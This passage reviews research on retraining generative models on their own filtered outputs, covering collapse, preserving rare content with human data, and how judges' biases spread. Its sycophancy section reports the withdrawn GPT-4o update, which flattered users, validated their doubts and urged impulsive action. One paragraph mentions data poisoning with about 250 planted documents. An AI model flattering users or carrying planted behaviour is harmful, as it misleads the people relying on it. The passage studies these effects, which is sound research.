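Tightening a filter can make a model worse even if the filter makes no mistakes. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a filter that has the true answer to every question and accepts any response within a set distance of it. When they retrained only some of a model's parameters, as developers often do to save computing power, the error first fell and then rose as they tightened the filter.

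One reason is that a strict filter leaves fewer examples. Another is that it changes which questions remain. If a model's responses vary little, they are close to the truth only on questions it already answers well, so a strict filter keeps those questions and discards the rest. The model then trains on what it can already do. If its responses vary more, some guesses on hard questions are close to the truth by luck, and training on these corrects the model. But too much randomness does harm, so error is lowest at a moderate level. This agrees with the earlier result that selection can improve a population only if its members differ.

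Sheen and Zhou repeatedly retrained the whole model, using large batches and a tolerance well below the random variation in the model's responses. The initial error shrank by at least a constant factor each round.

They also tested the idea with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. A simple model predicted a rating for each pair, they added random noise to the predictions, and the filter kept those within a chosen tolerance of the human rating. After one round of retraining, a medium tolerance gave the lowest error on new sentences. This may be partly because the human ratings were inconsistent, so a very strict filter would have kept predictions that matched the raters' accidental errors.

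Filters matter less when most outputs are already good. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training AI agents on command-line tasks with and without a verifier to filter the examples. On one set of tasks, about 72% of the examples passed, and removing the failures barely changed the score, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, only about half passed, and filtering raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Even that gain is about as large as the scores' reported uncertainty, but the filtered model used half the data.

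A strict check on each item does not preserve the proportions of the whole collection either. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes 15 rounds in which a program created new command-line tasks from earlier ones. A task could pass only if its reference solution worked when run. Even so, the mix of words in the task descriptions was further from that of three standard benchmarks in the last round than in the first. This is useful for a developer who wants new kinds of tasks, but it would make a model meant to imitate human writing less faithful.

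### Can a model filter its own outputs?

Filters in which a model judges its own outputs are easy to apply, but in the eigenvalue experiment the transformer often failed to recognise its own good answers. Feng and colleagues had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. For 60% of the problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. When they chose the candidate that the model rated most probable, only 19% of the chosen answers were right, slightly fewer than when the model gave a single answer in the usual way.

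Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that if new training data contain no fresh information about the real distribution, no method of learning from them can beat the best use of the original data. A filter built only from the model's own probabilities adds no such information, so it cannot beat that limit. It may still allow some progress, because the first model may not have made the best use of its data.

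Fresh information can also enter through the questions. In the summarisation experiment, Llama-2 improved by selecting from its own summaries of articles that were not in its original training set. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the new articles and to the filter's tendency to choose summaries that are easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue test, self-selection changed only the answers.

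*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) finds that, across earlier studies, training loops that mainly recycle a model's own outputs tend to degrade, while those that use a reliable check or a stable outside reference can succeed.

Some systems fall in between. *From Valid to Useful* (2026) describes a recommendation model that generates imaginary sequences of users' choices and checks them with its own rankings. It accepts an addition only if at least one unused item from the source sequence remains among its top predictions. At first the source sequences are records of real users, so the check relies on outside data. Later rounds can also start from generated sequences, which makes the link to outside data less direct, although the real records stay in the training set.

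### A few good answers from outside

Selection alone cannot supply what a model is unable to produce, but Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Collapse* that very little outside help is enough under certain conditions. In each round of their method, the model makes several attempts at every problem and a perfect checker keeps the correct ones. The problems it failed go to an outside labeller, who may be wrong most of the time. All the labeller's answers enter the training set unchecked, along with the model's correct ones.

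Let β be the share of the labeller's answers that are right. The proof shows that the set of failed problems shrinks by at least a fraction β each round. After the labeller supplies a right answer, the model has a reasonable chance of reproducing it, and the checker then keeps it. If one in ten of the labeller's answers is right and there are 7,000 problems, the theorem guarantees 99% accuracy after 74 rounds with 175 attempts per problem, except for a small chance of failure.

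The assumptions are demanding. The checker must never make a mistake, and the labeller must keep the same success rate on the problems that remain. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably solve the easiest problems first and then do worse on the rest. They suggest that an improving model could offset this by giving people nearly correct solutions to repair.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. To imitate a weak labeller, they gave the original model extra attempts at the hard problems. For each one, they used the model's correct answers if it found any and a random wrong answer if it did not. The table shows the results after five rounds.

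| Training data | New maths problems solved | Training programs solved at first attempt | Training programs solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 22% | 23% | 70% |
| All outputs, no filter | 15% | 23% | 40% |
| Correct outputs only | 37% | 63% | 69% |
| Correct outputs plus weak answers | 45% | 69% | 84% |

Filtering alone reversed the decline and matched the 37% that the model reached when trained on human-written maths solutions. But in programming, filtering hardly changed the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. The model became much more likely to give solutions it could already produce, without finding many new ones. Adding the weak answers increased the number of problems it could solve, even though some of those answers were wrong, but they made little difference on programming problems outside the training set.

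All these experiments used people's judgments only as recorded answers, ratings or examples, or through programs built from them. None had people judge a generative model's outputs round after round. DarwinTunes had live listeners but no trained model. A recorded answer stays the same for all 15 rounds, but live judges can tire, disagree or change their tastes. If they did, the verifier's centre, in Yi and colleagues' terms, would move, and the model would move toward the new centre.

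## What keeps rare content alive when selection narrows the outputs?

A filter cannot bring back woodcuts that a model has stopped producing, so rare content needs either a supply from outside the loop or a filter that deliberately protects variety. Fresh human data provide that outside supply for a model, as migrants from another population do in biology.

### Fresh human data as migration

Suppose each training set contains n outputs from the previous model and m new examples made by people. Gilestro calculated the diversity at which this loop settles:

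H_eq = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the diversity of the human data.

Like the formula for drift, this one comes from tracing two random outputs back to their training examples, but here some of the examples are human-made. If the outputs trace back to two different examples, at least one of them human-made, they are of different kinds with probability H* on average, because the human data keep each kind's average frequency at its original level. Diversity settles where H is the same from one round to the next.

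When human examples are a small minority, the formula simplifies to

H_eq ≈ H* · 2m / (2m + 1).

| Human examples per generation (m) | Share of the human data's diversity kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

The result does not depend on n, the number of inherited outputs. Ten human pictures per round keep 95% of the diversity whether the model inherits a thousand pictures or a million. A larger inherited sample makes the human pictures a smaller share of the data, but it also slows drift by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Conservation biologists rely on the same cancellation when they recommend a fixed number of migrants, one per generation, rather than a percentage of the population.

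Gilestro also points out that the curve is smooth, with no threshold amount of human data at which a collapsing loop becomes safe. Anyone who quotes a minimum is therefore choosing how much diversity to keep.

Real networks that sharpen the distribution need somewhat more human data than the formula implies. Gilestro's image autoencoder lost 29 of its 30 kinds of digit when it trained only on its own generated images, but kept all 30 when real digits made up about 10% of the data. In the simulation with exact copying, 5% was enough.

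### A single rare kind needs many more examples

Diversity H depends mostly on common kinds of picture, so a training loop can keep 95% of H and still lose woodcuts. With ten human butterfly pictures per round, H settles at about 0.17 instead of 0.18, but only one round in ten includes a human woodcut.

The chance that a kind of content with frequency p appears at least once among m human examples is about 1 − e^(−mp), which is 63% when m equals 1/p. For a 63% chance of including a woodcut, at 1% frequency, each round needs about 100 human pictures. Something that occurs once in ten thousand examples needs about ten thousand. A 95% chance takes about three times as many.

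Gilestro treats 1/p as a lower bound, because the next round of sampling can lose a single copy again. By a rough calculation from the same model, woodcuts are missing from a little over 40% of the training sets in a loop with a thousand inherited pictures and ten human ones per round. With a hundred human pictures per round, that falls to less than 2%.

Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to teach a model some unusual behaviour, fit this pattern. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 planted documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw twenty times as much text as the smallest. The effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the text.

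Human data protect rare items only in the topics they cover. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 kinds of item into ten topics. About half of one topic's rare items survived when all the human examples came from that topic, but only 7% did when the same number of examples covered all ten. A developer who wants to keep woodcuts should therefore collect woodcuts made by people rather than more butterfly pictures in general.

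### When users dislike the rare kind

These calculations assume that nobody selects against rare content. Suppose instead that users enlarge woodcuts half as readily as other pictures, and that human pictures, 1% of them woodcuts, make up a share g of each training set. Selection halves the frequency of the inherited woodcuts every round while the human pictures add new ones. In a large training set, the frequency of woodcuts settles at about

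1% · 2g / (1 + g).

Woodcuts settle at 0.67% if half of the data are human, 0.18% if a tenth are, and 0.02% if a hundredth are. The share of human data matters here because drift weakens as the training set grows, but selection does not. Ten human pictures in a million would offset drift well but hardly offset this preference.

The number of woodcuts people contribute still determines how many are in the next model's training set. When human pictures are a small minority, each human woodcut leads to an average of one more copy over all later rounds (half a copy in the next round, a quarter in the one after that, and so on). The training set therefore holds about twice as many woodcuts as people contributed in the latest round. That may be enough for a model to learn what a woodcut is, even if it rarely produces one unless prompted.

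### Keeping the old data

Collecting new human work costs money, so many developers keep what they have and add generated data to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this practice by training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They used the models to generate an equally large set of new stories, then trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Error on the original kind of story rose when the model trained only on new stories, but stayed level or fell when it trained on all of them.

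The larger dataset does not explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on purely generated datasets that grew at the same pace, and these models still got worse, though more slowly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a similar test with medical data, in which generated clinical text grew from 5,000 to 25,000 samples over four generations and generated chest X-rays grew from 500 to 2,500 images. The extra data gave minimal protection.

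Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of drug-like molecules, keeping its error roughly constant over eight rounds. It worked less well for faces, where error rose slowly. The faces still varied in major ways, such as apparent gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared even though the original photographs stayed in the pool.

For simple statistical models, theory limits the damage, as the earlier bound of π²/6 times the first model's error shows. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out exactly how much variance a bell curve keeps when every round adds n samples to the pool. In the long run, its expected variance is the original variance multiplied by

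sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With ten samples per round it keeps 84% of its variance, and with a hundred it keeps 98%.

Training on an ever-growing dataset takes more compute with each run, so Kazdan and colleagues tried training on a fixed number of examples drawn from the accumulated pool. They tested this in five settings, including fine-tuning language models. Error was higher than with the whole pool but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

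*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) studies loops that keep the original data but use only the latest batch of outputs. Its main theorem guarantees stability if the first model is good enough and the original data remain a large enough share of every training set. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the proof covers training sets in which up to a third of the data is generated. A loop that exceeds this limit can still be stable, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

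A model can keep its variety and still drift away from the first model. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that enough real data in every round prevents a language model from losing all its variety. But its word probabilities stay close to those of the first model only if the amount of generated data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. In a simulation from the same paper, adding generated data barely changed the spread of the distribution but moved it further from the first model.

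### Adding new human data

Retained data also have a limit that no mixing rule can remove. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) point out in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that generated samples that all descend from one batch of human data cannot contain more information than that batch. New human data can add information.

Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping a fixed set of real faces in the training data only slowed the decline of their face generators, whereas enough fresh real data stopped it. In a test with bell curves, they combined 100 new real samples with 900 generated ones each round. The loop settled at the same distance from the true distribution whether the first model had trained on 100 real samples or 1,000.

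Some generated data improved the results because it carried information from real samples of earlier rounds, but more than a certain amount made the results worse. That limit was lower when the models favoured their most typical outputs, which the experiment used as a stand-in for quality selection. A loop with strong selection can therefore use less generated data before its results get worse.

He and colleagues calculated that when each round of training adds equal amounts of new human data and generated data, the best weight for the human data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When a model estimates an average, this weighting reduces the variance of its estimate to 62% of what the new human data alone would give. Weighting all examples equally reduces it to 67%. The difference is small here, but they show that equal weighting can be very inefficient when most of the data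 are generated. To weight the human data separately, a developer must know which examples are human.

He and colleagues' weight of 0.618 need not conflict with Gilestro's result that ten human examples can be enough in a training set of any size. They minimise average error, to which every example contributes, while Gilestro asks how much diversity survives.

### Lasting harm from a small synthetic share

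Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main result concerns a single round of training in which a model learns a straight-line rule with d inputs from n examples. If a share f of the examples is synthetic, the error on real data is about

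σ² · d/n + f² · c²,

where σ² is the noise in the examples and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic rule and the real one.

As n grows, the noise term shrinks but the f²c² term does not, because the model converges to a compromise between the two rules that is wrong by f times the gap.

With 100 inputs, σ² and c² both equal to 1, and 10,000 examples, the noise term is 0.01 and a 1% synthetic share adds only 0.0001. With a million examples, the noise term falls to 0.0001, so the same 1% share doubles the error. With a hundred million, the error is about a hundred times what it would be with human data alone.

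Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because any fixed weight leaves some error. As the dataset grows, the best weight in this model approaches zero, which amounts to discarding the synthetic data.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw the same levelling off in small networks trained on handwritten digits. They also mixed generated stories into the training data of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed its improvement. They expected a plateau with more data but did not train long enough to reach one.

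The size of the harm depends on c, so the kind of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. If a filter halves the gap, the lasting error falls to a quarter of its size. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports results consistent with this. In one round of training, web text rephrased by a model could improve results when mixed with natural text. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

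The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data also varies widely between ways of generating tasks for AI agents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three methods and found that the success rate fell 5% below that of training on real tasks alone at 9.4 synthetic items per real item for one method, 3.4 for another and 1.4 for the third. Performance fell sooner for methods whose data moved away from the real data more quickly.

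### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each group compared.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilestro | Fresh human examples every round | Diversity of the human data | A few examples keep most diversity, but rare kinds need many |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Old data plus every generated batch | Error of the first model | Error stays bounded in theory and in most experiments |
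| Alemohammad and colleagues | Fixed or fresh real data | Quality, variety and distance from real images | Fixed data slow the decline, and enough fresh data stop it |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A constant synthetic share in a growing dataset | Error after training on real data alone | A gap remains however large the dataset |

A developer might start with 10,000 human examples and accumulate 990,000 generated ones. In the straight-line example above, the first model's error is 0.01, and according to the theory of accumulation, the error of later models stays below about 0.0164. A model trained on a million human examples would have an error of 0.0001, so the loop's error could be more than a hundred times as large even though the loop has not collapsed.

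Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number or the share of human examples matters more. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of human-written and generated answers. The number of human answers explained 59% of the variation in error on human text, and their share explained 34%. Both effects were statistically significant.

With 1,024 human answers or fewer, adding about a thousand generated ones helped. With more human answers, adding generated ones almost always hurt, and a purely human dataset could beat a mixture with ten times as many human answers. The experiment covers only one round, so it does not test Gilestro's formula, but its results agree with the calculations above, in which the count matters for drift and the share for selection and systematic errors.

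Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely if human and generated data accumulate together. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and think it is unclear how much and how quickly.

### Quotas for each category

A developer can stop a filter from favouring a single style by selecting separately within each style. For example, they could keep the best tenth of the photographs, of the watercolours and of the woodcuts. This keeps the proportions of the styles the same while still improving quality within each one. Yi and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in the experiment described earlier.

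Quotas can preserve rare content with very little loss of quality. Suppose woodcuts make up 10% of the pictures and people rate them one point lower than the other styles on average, while ratings within every style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the developer keeps the highest-rated tenth of all pictures, about 1.3% of the selected ones are woodcuts. Keeping the highest-rated tenth of each style instead holds woodcuts at 10% and lowers the average rating of the selected pictures by only about 0.05 points.

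The downside of a quota is larger if people rate its category much lower than others or if outputs in that category are often faulty. Quotas also protect only the categories someone has defined. They did not stop Yi and colleagues' verifier from filtering out unusual ways of drawing each digit. Someone has to label the outputs by category too, which is easy for digits and hard for styles of prose.

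### Rewards for rarity

In nature, a variant sometimes has an advantage because it is rare. If predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, the rarer colours survive better. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It preserves variety, because a variant loses its advantage as it spreads.

A filter can imitate this by multiplying each kind's fitness by

(its share in the human data / its current share)^γ,

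where γ sets the strength of the correction. According to the selection equation, each kind then settles at its human share multiplied by e^(r/γ) and rescaled, where r is its reward. This is the same expression as for preference training with a penalty weight of γ.

In the earlier example, where woodcuts start at 10% with twice the fitness of the other styles, the correction keeps woodcuts from taking over. They settle at 18% with γ = 1 and at 31% with γ = 0.5, which are the shares they would reach after one and two rounds of ordinary selection, respectively. This lowers the reward, since mean fitness settles at 1.18 or 1.31 instead of 2.

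The correction needs reliable estimates of how common each kind is. A simpler rule that rewards anything unusual doesn't need each kind's share of the human data, but it can favour mistakes. An eight-legged butterfly is rare in human-made pictures too, so a novelty score might rank it above a well-drawn butterfly of a common species. A novelty reward works best with a check on quality.

### Choosing images that are far apart

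In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter of this kind on diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. They found that over several rounds these models stopped producing new images and began to copy their training images. The copying increased as the training data became less spread out (lower in entropy), so their filter is designed to keep entropy high.

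The method starts with one random image from the pool, then repeatedly adds the image that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, until the training set is full. A separate network converts the images to lists of numbers, so that distance reflects what the pictures show rather than individual pixels.

In one test, the researchers drew a fixed number of images each round from a pool of real and generated ones. By the eighth round, the FID, which measures distance from real images, was 75.7 with random selection and 44.7 with the filter. The filter reduced the deterioration, but the images were still worse than in the early rounds.

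Much of the gain probably came from human data. In the test with faces, 65% of the images the filter chose in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. The generated images were tightly clustered, so the real ones stood out as unusual. The filter found the real images without any labels, but only because they were still in the pool.

The filter also helped when Shi and colleagues used guidance, a common setting that makes pictures clearer but less varied. On handwritten digits, the FID (lower is better) at the eighth round was 66.2 with guidance alone and 22.4 with guidance and the filter. Preserving variety therefore did not require lower quality.

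The filter may stretch the distribution too far by collecting extreme images. The researchers also propose a less strict version, which accepts any image beyond a certain distance from the others and lowers that distance until the set is full. It did better than the strict version on faces when only generated images were available. Filtering also takes a lot of computation. Choosing 8,192 images from a pool eight times that size requires roughly half a billion comparisons, and that number grows with the square of the dataset size if the pool grows in proportion.

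### Favouring text that looks human

Training text from the web seldom comes with a label that tells who or what wrote it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate the probability q that a text is machine-generated. They then drew training texts at random with weights proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b corrects for the detector's tendency to classify texts as generated. A text that looked human could enter the training set several times, up to a limit of ten.

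The detector classified about 95% of texts correctly when they resembled its training data and 86% when they came from unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. Drayson and colleagues used it in ten-generation loops with two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Every training pool contained some human text from Wikipedia.

In all twelve combinations of model, sampling method and data mixture tested, the final model predicted human text better than one trained on the whole pool. Perplexity was 26% lower in one case and between 1.5% and 7.4% lower in the others. When the pool held equal amounts of human and generated text, the method even beat training on the human text alone.

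The filter's effect on variety was less uniform. It reduced repetition within texts in nine of the twelve cases. The exceptions were the three in which GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution. There the unfiltered loop had produced more varied text, but much of it was incoherent. The filter made the text slightly less diverse but closer to human writing. In three cases with SmolLM2, the filtered text resembled human writing less than the unfiltered text did.

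A detector can also penalise human authors whose style it mistakes for a machine's. If it gives their texts low weights in every round, it removes the kind of rare content that fresh human data should supply. Detection also becomes harder as generated text becomes more like human text, as Bakshi and Chakraborty's calculation showed.

Drayson and colleagues also found that the way a model samples its outputs can matter as much as a filter. When SmolLM2 trained only on its own continuations, free sampling raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 14.8 over nine rounds of retraining. A mild preference for likely words raised it to 23.7 and cut the diversity of the text by about 70%. For GPT-2, free sampling was the most harmful of the random methods, so more random sampling is not always safer.

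### Curators with different tastes

Human selection might preserve variety without a special filter because people like different things. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) studied this mathematically in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. In their model, the fitness of each picture is e^(r + ε), where r is the shared reward and ε is a random difference in taste.

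These differences average out. Without reference data, the loop ends with only the outputs that have the highest average fitness, much as it does when everybody agrees. The result is also fragile, because when two styles tie, a tiny shift in taste can eventually eliminate one.

Reference data remove this fragility. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop has a single stable outcome if the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of pictures per choice. Ferbach and colleagues' bound has the same condition. With four pictures per choice, the condition requires more than three quarters of the training data to be reference data, which leaves little room for selection to improve the outputs. The work is theoretical and does not measure how real users would affect quality.

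Tastes average out in this model because it draws a separate random difference in taste for each picture, as if a different person had rated each one. Real users have consistent tastes. Someone who loves woodcuts will choose a woodcut from almost any grid that contains one, and each user's choice adds one picture to the training set, no matter how few people share that user's taste.

This can protect a minority style. Suppose some users like woodcuts ten times as much as photographs and all the others have the opposite preference. If everyone chooses from a very large number of pictures, applying the selection equation to each group separately shows that woodcuts can survive as long as at least 9% of users prefer them. In Zhao and colleagues' model, half the users would have to prefer woodcuts for them to survive. This may help explain why Falahati and colleagues found that several favourites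 can survive when curators disagree.

Woodcuts need more supporters to survive when preferences are weaker or grids are smaller. If people like their favourite style only twice as much as the other, a third of users must prefer woodcuts. If each user chooses from four pictures, about 30% must prefer woodcuts even when the preference is tenfold, because most grids contain no woodcut to choose.

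## What biases do human judges put into the model?

Differences in taste among judges can preserve a minority style, but judges also share many tastes, and some of these have little to do with quality. Human selection passes these shared tastes on to the model even when every judge is careful and honest.

### Why a small bias grows

Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of choices, whereas a bias favours the same kind of output every time. Suppose half of a model's butterflies face left, and users are 5% more likely to enlarge those than the rest. The ratio of left-facing to right-facing butterflies then grows by 5% per round, and after 50 rounds 92% of them face left. If the preference switched direction at random from round to round, the share would typically end up between 41% and 59%.

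Keeping old data limits drift but does not correct a bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) compares loops of simple statistical models with and without a biased filter. For a distribution with many extreme values, keeping old data held the spread near its initial level. Adding the filter cut the spread from about 2.0 to 0.24 at every sample size tested. When new data replaced the old, the filter eliminated the smallest group in a mixture at 100 and 300 samples per round, and nearly did so at 500.

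### A filter with no favourite class

A filter can favour some kinds of output even if nobody intends it to. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded airplanes. In another version, they rewarded any picture that a classifier could confidently place in one of the ten classes, with a reward of 15 times the classifier's highest class probability.

The average reward rose every round, and the classes became more and more unequal. The classifier was right about 92% of the time overall, but its confidence was higher for some classes than others. With a multiplier of 15, a picture classified with 99% confidence has nearly four times the fitness of one classified with 90% confidence. Three independent runs gave similar curves, which suggests that the filter caused the inequality, since chance would probably have favoured different classes in different runs.

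Ferbach and colleagues then made two thirds of each training set real pictures. The classes stayed close to equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. The classes stayed stable partly because one that makes up 10% of the real pictures can't fall below 6.7% of a training set with this mix. The remedy worked because the real pictures were balanced. Human data that already favour some groups would pull the model towards those proportions instead.

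### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues, from existing preference data, that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Training a model on such preferences should make it agree with users more.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief. In terms of the selection equation, their result is

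change in p = p · (1 − p) · (w_agree − w_correct) / w̄,

where w_agree and w_correct are the average fitness of answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, and w̄ is the overall average.

If a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and agreement has a 20% fitness advantage, one round of selection raises the share of agreeing answers to 34%, and ten rounds would raise it to 73%. A model that starts at 1% would reach only about 6% after ten rounds. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude from their formula that the bias has little to amplify if the model is confident in what it knows.

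The average reward for a type of answer can fail to predict whether selection will make it more common, because fitness grows exponentially with reward and a few very popular answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, each with a reward of 0.5. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these have a reward of 0, while 1% are so charming that they have a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and after one round of selection agreement falls from 50% to 42% of answers. But it then rises to 65% after two rounds and 95% after three, as the charming answers become more common. A developer who tested the model after the first round would conclude that selection was reducing sycophancy.

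Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user, by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This does not remove the sycophancy the model already had. The developer must also be able to tell which answers endorse a false belief, since penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming what is true.

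People may like flattery less than these results suggest, at least when it is aimed at somebody else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of answers to questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. People chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. However, the researchers generated the questions, so the human judges were not reading praise of their own opinions, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button usually are.

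### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

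OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data. The case also involves a single update, not many generations of retraining. Even so, it shows that a widely used product can get worse while the people who try it say they like it. Before the release, a small group of trial users responded well to the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good.

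Expert judges did somewhat better than users here, though one case can't show how often experts are right. Some of OpenAI's testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. The company released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when other measurements look good.

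### Length, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied four features of style: length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For each one, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewritten versions separates the feature's effect from other effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

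The automated judges disagreed with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of cases across all five features, including flattery. The reward models favoured list-style answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Across the features, the correlation was −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference. A developer who replaces people with a reward model can therefore reinforce a style that people mildly dislike.

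The data used to train reward models may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from one widely used collection, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these as human choices, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, classify the collection as a hybrid, so some of the preferences may come from machines.

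The table shows how far such preferences would move a model if half of its answers had the feature at first and the judge always chose between two random answers.

| Judge's preference | Chance of choosing the answer with the feature | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon, in the training comparisons | 54.4% | 52% | 61% | 71% |
| Lists, in the training comparisons | 65.5% | 58% | 84% | 97% |
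| Lists, reward models on rewritten pairs | 89.5% | 70% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

The two figures for lists come from different sets of answers, so the gap between them does not measure how much the reward models exaggerated the preference. On the rewritten pairs, people often preferred lists too, and the models' choices differed from theirs only about 15% of the time.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% but was still 32.5%, and the average gap between how often people and models favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on a standard test held up. The correction covers only features that somebody has thought to list.

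### Familiar wording

People also tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long known that repeated exposure makes things more likeable and that statements seem truer when they are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues looked for this "typicality bias" in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same question and having equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's typicality by the probability a language model assigned to its words.

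When two answers in HelpSteer were equally correct, the more typical one had better odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating, by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 for each standard deviation of difference in typicality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the choices in one of those four, so the HelpSteer result is stronger evidence about people. It may still overstate the bias, because typical wording may also be clearer.

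Zhang and colleagues add a typicality term with weight α to the reward in preference training. The ideal model then gives each output a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality/β),

where β is the penalty weight for moving away from the starting model. Among equally good outputs, typicality breaks the tie, and common outputs become more common still. When the researchers asked a trained model five times for a joke about cars, they got the same joke about a fork in the road each time.

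Because t rounds of ideal selection correspond to a penalty weight of 1/t, the exponent after t rounds is 1 + αt. If α were 0.1, ten rounds would square the ratio of photographs to woodcuts, from 90:1 to 8,100:1. This assumes people's idea of what is typical doesn't change. If they grew used to each new model's outputs and judged the next batch by that standard, the ratio would pass 100,000:1 in ten rounds, as in the earlier example of a network that sharpens its outputs.

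To counter this loss of diversity, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. It made the model's creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with ordinary prompting. It also recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before preference training, which means that much of the lost variety was still in the model.

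Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. In one test, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for up to 100, and 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. In a training loop, either method would give judges more variety to choose from but would not change their preference for the familiar.

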